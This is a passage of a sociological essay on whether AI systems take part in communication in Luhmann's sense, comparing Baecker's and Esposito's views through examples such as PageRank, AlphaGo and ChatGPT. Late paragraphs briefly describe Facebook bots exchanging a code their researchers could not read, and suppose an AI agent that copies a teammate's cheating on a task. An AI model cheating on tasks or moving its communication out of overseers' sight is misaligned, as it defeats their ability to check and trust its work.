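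The same paper discusses boundary objects, Star's term for things that several groups can use although each sees something different in them. Star and Griesemer found examples in the history of a zoological museum in Berkeley. Amateur collectors and conservationists drew maps of California showing trails and places for collecting. The museum's biologists used the same outline of the state but filled it with shaded "life zones". The groups could work together without agreeing on what they were looking at, and Star's test is whether a computer system can support this kind of cooperation.

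Baecker changes the test in stages. In *Im physikalischen Register* (2025), an essay on Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of AI, he stays close to Star and asks whether machines can be useful in the work of a community. He adds that one may "perhaps" say they "take part" in its communication. In the 2026 book, he asks whether a machine can find its way cooperatively into social systems, including those with people, and he says the engineers' task is to teach it social behaviour. By the time of the Leipzig keynote, he asks whether the machine is intelligent enough to fit into social communities.

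These later versions no longer mention usefulness, or the community that modifies the system as it works. Star assessed people and a system together, whereas Baecker assesses an ability of the machine. His test is therefore narrower than hers, but it has to show more, because he wants it to help settle whether a machine participates in communication. The museum's maps were useful to several groups and helped them cooperate, yet nobody would say that a map took part in the conversation. Usefulness alone is therefore not enough to show participation, although a chatbot, unlike a map, can adapt.

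In the 2025 essay, Baecker says that the machines can be regarded as having passed the test, because it describes the conditions under which people could develop AI in the first place. He does not cite trials or performance figures. Pasquinelli traces AI back to the division of labour, from Charles Babbage's analysis of factory work in 1832 to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network. Baecker concludes that technology is social life in solidified form. But if that is why machines pass, looms and steam engines should pass too, and the test can't identify what is new about computers.

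He sets a much harder standard in the 2026 book. He recalls Luhmann's conjecture that engineers might find consciousness easier to produce than social behaviour, since quick thinking is not enough to join in open communication. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, managed this only because it met every statement with a sympathetic question. A machine could be useful at work long before it could cope with open communication, so the pass of 2025 concerns a different question from the verdict of 2011 and does not overturn it.

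The 2025 essay also contains such a reservation. Discussing Pasquinelli's account of neural networks, Baecker writes that AI calculates but does not yet distinguish, if distinguishing begins only when a system closes itself off from its environment and thereby comes into being. He had already found this closure missing in 2020.

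## Esposito's artificial communication and where it parts from Baecker

Baecker credits machines with an intelligence of their own, even if an alien one. Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication?*, leaves intelligence out of her explanation. She argues that algorithms became useful when their designers stopped trying to copy the human mind, and that these algorithms reproduce communication. She calls this "artificial communication", also the title of her 2022 book.

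Esposito illustrates this with machine translation. Programmers used to teach computers vocabulary and grammar, as a teacher would, and the results were often comic. In *Kommunikation mit unverständlichen Maschinen* ("Communication with Incomprehensible Machines"), Esposito (2024) recalls "a big fan of your work" being translated into German as a large electric fan. Translation improved once programs instead searched huge collections of multilingual text for regularities. They can now translate from Chinese even though their programmers may not know the language. Esposito compares this with aviation, which succeeded only after people stopped building machines that flapped their wings.

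Esposito argues that even Turing's test measured whether a machine could keep up its side of a conversation without the other person noticing anything odd. The test does not define intelligence and, in her view, never measured it. She thinks conversational ability is what people need from a machine, since a highly intelligent machine that could not communicate its results would be useless.

Luhmann's concept suits such a partner because it starts from the receiver. If a man waves away a fly and his neighbour takes it for a greeting and waves back, communication has occurred, whatever the man was thinking. Both of them can think, however, whereas a watch gives people information without thinking, and people don't get angry with it for being late or wonder what it wants. Esposito therefore has to show that an algorithm can do more than a watch, and that something in the exchange serves the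 function of double contingency.

### How a search engine surprises its users

Her main example is PageRank, the method Google introduced in the late 1990s for ranking web pages. Suppose Ben wants to settle the argument with Anna and searches for the minimum legal temperature in an office.

Long before he does so, people who run websites have linked to other sites for reasons of their own. PageRank uses these links and ignores what the pages say. In the simplest version, each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to, so the rank of a page u is

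R(u) = Σ R(v) / N(v)

where the sum covers every page v that links to u, and N(v) is the number of links on v. Imagine a web of three pages. A trade union links to a legal guide, the guide links to the union and to a heating forum, and the forum links to the union. If the ranks add up to 1, the union and the guide get 0.4 each and the forum gets 0.2. The guide and the forum have one incoming link each, but the guide ranks twice as high because the union passes on its whole rank to it, while the guide splits its own between two pages. The definition is circular, so a computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

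Google also works out what a page is about from the words people use when they link to it. It records which result Ben clicks, how long he reads and how he rewords his query, and uses this to rank later results, including those Anna sees. By 2016 it was using more than 200 such signals.

The list Ben gets answers his question, could have come out differently and may well surprise him. Neither the programmers nor any page's author chose the order. The surprise comes from the behaviour of all the people who linked, clicked and gave up, which the algorithm has turned into an answer. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency".

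In Esposito's term "virtual contingency", "virtual" refers to the image in a mirror, which shows real things in a place where they are not. Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* ("The Technical Contingency of Communication"), traces the term to an idea Esposito had in 1993. Someone who uses a card index or a single computer gets back their own notes, so altered that they no longer recognise them and can be surprised. Robotic toys work in a similar way, because children read their own intentions into them. Networked computers add the behaviour of other people, so the user sees strangers in the mirror as well as themselves. Esposito does not claim that the user has met another person this way, since the strangers are not communicating with the user.

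### Machines that nobody understands

The 2024 book contains lectures that Esposito gave in Graz in November 2023. She applies her idea there to ChatGPT and adds that the lack of understanding is mutual. The machine does not understand the texts it produces, and often nobody, not even its programmers, can reconstruct how it produced them.

Esposito thinks this alarms people because they judge machines by the standard of the mind. She finds the same mistake in Plato's warning in the *Phaedrus* that writing would destroy memory. Plato was right that people would stop learning epics by heart, but society came to remember far more than before because it kept its memory in books. She adds that partners in communication have always been opaque to each other, since nobody has access to anyone else's thoughts.

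If the machine understands nothing, it still has to get its fitting answers from somewhere. Esposito's answer is that people who do understand help it at three stages:

- **Training:** the model learns from text that people wrote which word is likely to come next.
- **Tuning:** people supply examples of good answers and score the model's attempts, say from +100 for a very good one to −100 for a bad one. The model learns to give answers that would score well.
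- **Prompting:** users word their requests so that the model can deal with them. Someone who asked whether a pear sinks in water could get a better answer by adding the pear's density, or by telling the model to think step by step.

Newer models work through such steps unprompted, which reduces the users' share, but people still have a large part in training and tuning.

In the lectures, Esposito also changes the status of her main example, the search engine, which she now describes as an improved library catalogue that puts users in touch with the people who wrote the texts they find. She says ChatGPT, by contrast, "becomes a participant" itself, because the poem or birthday song a user asks for did not exist before. Yet in 2017 she had said that Google's answers, too, would not exist if nobody had asked for them. She now seems to require a participant to produce a new text, not just a new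 order, without saying why the order no longer suffices. She is also more definite than in 2017, when she left open whether algorithms were communication partners at all.

### Where the surprise has to come from

Baecker comes closest to discussing this idea in his 2020 congress paper. He writes that apps, posts and other digital objects are so deeply embedded in dealings with people that it is hard to deny them a social existence. But, citing Esposito, he adds that their contingency is at most virtual, because it depends on users who take advantage of the objects' opacity and credit them with the ability to choose. He does not use the term "virtual double contingency" or say where he differs from her, so the comparison is this report's own.

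Baecker's wording fits Esposito's example of robotic toys better than her example of the search engine. A child imagines the toy's choices, but other people actually made the choices behind Ben's search results, whatever he believes about the algorithm.

Baecker's condition of independence requires a participant that could turn away. Esposito agrees that algorithms lack this freedom, writing that none of them "can independently generate contingency", but she does not require it. For her it is enough that the machine processes what people have done and returns it as an answer to a particular user. Answering a particular user is essential, because a bestseller list also reflects the choices of many strangers and can surprise its readers, but it does not respond to them.

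This lower requirement leaves out part of double contingency, in which each side reacts to the other and each could have acted otherwise. When Ben searches, the algorithm reacts to him but could not have acted otherwise. The people whose links it uses could have acted otherwise, but they are not reacting to Ben. "Virtual" is an accurate word for this, because both features are present but no single partner has both, as Baecker's stricter condition would require.

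Esposito also discusses AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 37th move in one game astonished experts, who said no human would have played it. Players studied the move and rethought their strategies, and Lee won the fourth game with an equally improbable move of his own. Esposito concludes that people can learn from an algorithm even though it can find only what its data implicitly contain. But AlphaGo started from amateurs' games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself, so move 37 can reflect little of any user's behaviour. Saying that the data "implicitly" contain a move also rules out very little, since the rules of Go implicitly contain Lee's winning move too.

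Language models fit Esposito's account better. In *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) argue that neural networks take in society's contingency through their training data, because society has already made many of the choices that a network later processes. They grant such networks some autonomy but consider it incomplete as long as a network cannot reflect on what it computes.

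On this view, even a chatbot's refusal to continue comes from the people who trained it. The refusal could still be the chatbot's own, because Ben also learned his manners from other people. Baecker would have to ask whether the chatbot can now depart from what it learned, and who sets the terms for doing so.

### Who has to understand

In 2001 Esposito argued that computers allow society to disturb itself without waiting for anyone's thoughts. She thought this could go on only for a time, because "sooner or later somebody must understand what the computer says". Harth and Lorenz quote this sentence and object that in Luhmann's theory only communication understands, an objection they also make to Fuchs. They add that if minds decided the matter, any individual could determine at will whether communication had taken place.

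This is part of their wider complaint that Esposito, Fuchs and Baecker all rely on a hidden human standard. They would rather drop double contingency as a minimum requirement and let communication determine who counts as a participant.

Their objection is fair to the 2001 wording but less fair to Esposito's 2017 article, which appeared a few months after theirs. In it, she says that the understanding in Luhmann's definition is social and does not coincide with what a receiver thinks. She still holds that communication needs participants who think. Luhmann made both claims, and they are compatible because minds can be necessary for communication without determining what counts as communication.

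Harth and Lorenz have a stronger point about the word "somebody". If understanding lies in the follow-up, it is unclear why a machine could not supply that follow-up. A Facebook experiment that Esposito describes in her lectures raises this question. Two algorithms developed their own code and exchanged results in it, but the researchers could not make sense of it. Facebook stopped the experiment because it wanted bots that could talk to people. Esposito takes this as evidence that people value machines for what the machines can tell them. By Harth and Lorenz's standard, the exchange might already have been communication if each algorithm treated the other's signals as something said, but nobody could tell whether they did.

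Influence between machines would not be enough to show understanding in Luhmann's sense. Suppose an AI agent sees a teammate cheat on a task and get away with it, and then cheats too. It may only have learned that the trick works, just as a hiker can learn from footprints that a path leads somewhere without treating them as a message. Understanding would mean, for example, taking the acceptance of the cheating as permission, but the two cases could look exactly alike from outside.

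Esposito's 2001 article also appealed to manners. In a passage that Harth and Lorenz quote, she wrote that users may communicate with a computer, but they know it is a machine and do not try to avoid offending or boring it. In 2017, however, she reported experiments which suggest that people can know this and still be polite to a computer. They judged a computer's work more favourably when they gave their verdict using that same computer, as if to spare its feelings, without realising it.

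These experiments are older than today's chatbots, and not everyone is polite to chatbots now, which is why Anthropic needs a rule against abusing its models. Politeness shows that people treat the machine as someone they can say something to, which makes a follow-up more likely, but it does not show that the machine has understood.

### Communication or a replacement for it

In a paper for the same 2020 congress as Baecker's, Höntsch accepts Esposito's description of virtual double contingency but denies that it is a form of communication. He considers it another way of processing information, which can replace communication.

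Baecker argues that Esposito has built too much on a borderline case. The man who waves away a fly is at least a system that refers to itself, and Luhmann holds that communication requires two such systems. Communication also has to attribute each utterance to somebody, or nobody knows whom to answer. Writing and printing solved this problem with the idea of an author. When networked computers combine data from countless people, there is no author to whom the next remark could be addressed. Esposito partly concedes this when she writes that understanding is no longer oriented to the meaning of an utterance.

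The argument works well for Ben's search results, but less well for a chatbot, which has a name and replies when somebody asks what it meant. Höntsch also assumes that computers can disturb communication only by supplying information, and minds only through utterance and understanding. If that is true, no machine can ever be a participant, but the assumption is close to what he set out to show. His practical proposal, which draws on the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, does not depend on it. He wants sociologists to study the institutions behind such exchanges, including who programs the computers and who puts them to use.

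Zönnchen and colleagues ask about meaning instead, and call what language models do "artificial meaning production". They deny that these models merely repeat phrases. A model stores words as long lists of numbers that reflect how the words relate to one another. Researchers also found that a model trained only on the moves of a board game had formed an internal representation of the board.

Meaning in Luhmann's sense, however, also requires a system to distinguish within its own operations between itself and everything else. A language model may write "Is this step correct?" in the middle of a calculation, but according to Zönnchen and colleagues it does so because those words are a likely continuation. They compare its output to algebra, where someone can transform an equation correctly without picturing the curve it describes, leaving that to the reader.

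This is close to Hippe's "proto-meaning", and closer still to Baecker's remark that AI calculates but does not yet distinguish. It is compatible with Esposito's view, because she never claimed that the machine grasps any meaning, and a producer of artificial meaning could well be a partner in artificial communication. But it is a reason against treating such a partner as a participant in Baecker's sense, because a participant must be able to refer to itself.

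Baecker had allowed for another possibility in 2004, in a passage that Harth and Lorenz quote. He wrote that the real emergency for Luhmann's theory would be communication that the theory could no longer describe. Höntsch avoids the emergency by keeping Luhmann's concept and placing exchanges with machines outside it. Since Luhmann's society consists only of communications, an evening that Ben spends talking to a chatbot would then take place outside society, and only what he tells Anna about it the next morning would belong to society. Esposito says something similar about rocks, which inform society only when a geologist reports on them. But rocks do not answer questions, and as people put more of their questions to machines, more of what they learn would fall outside society under Höntsch's solution.
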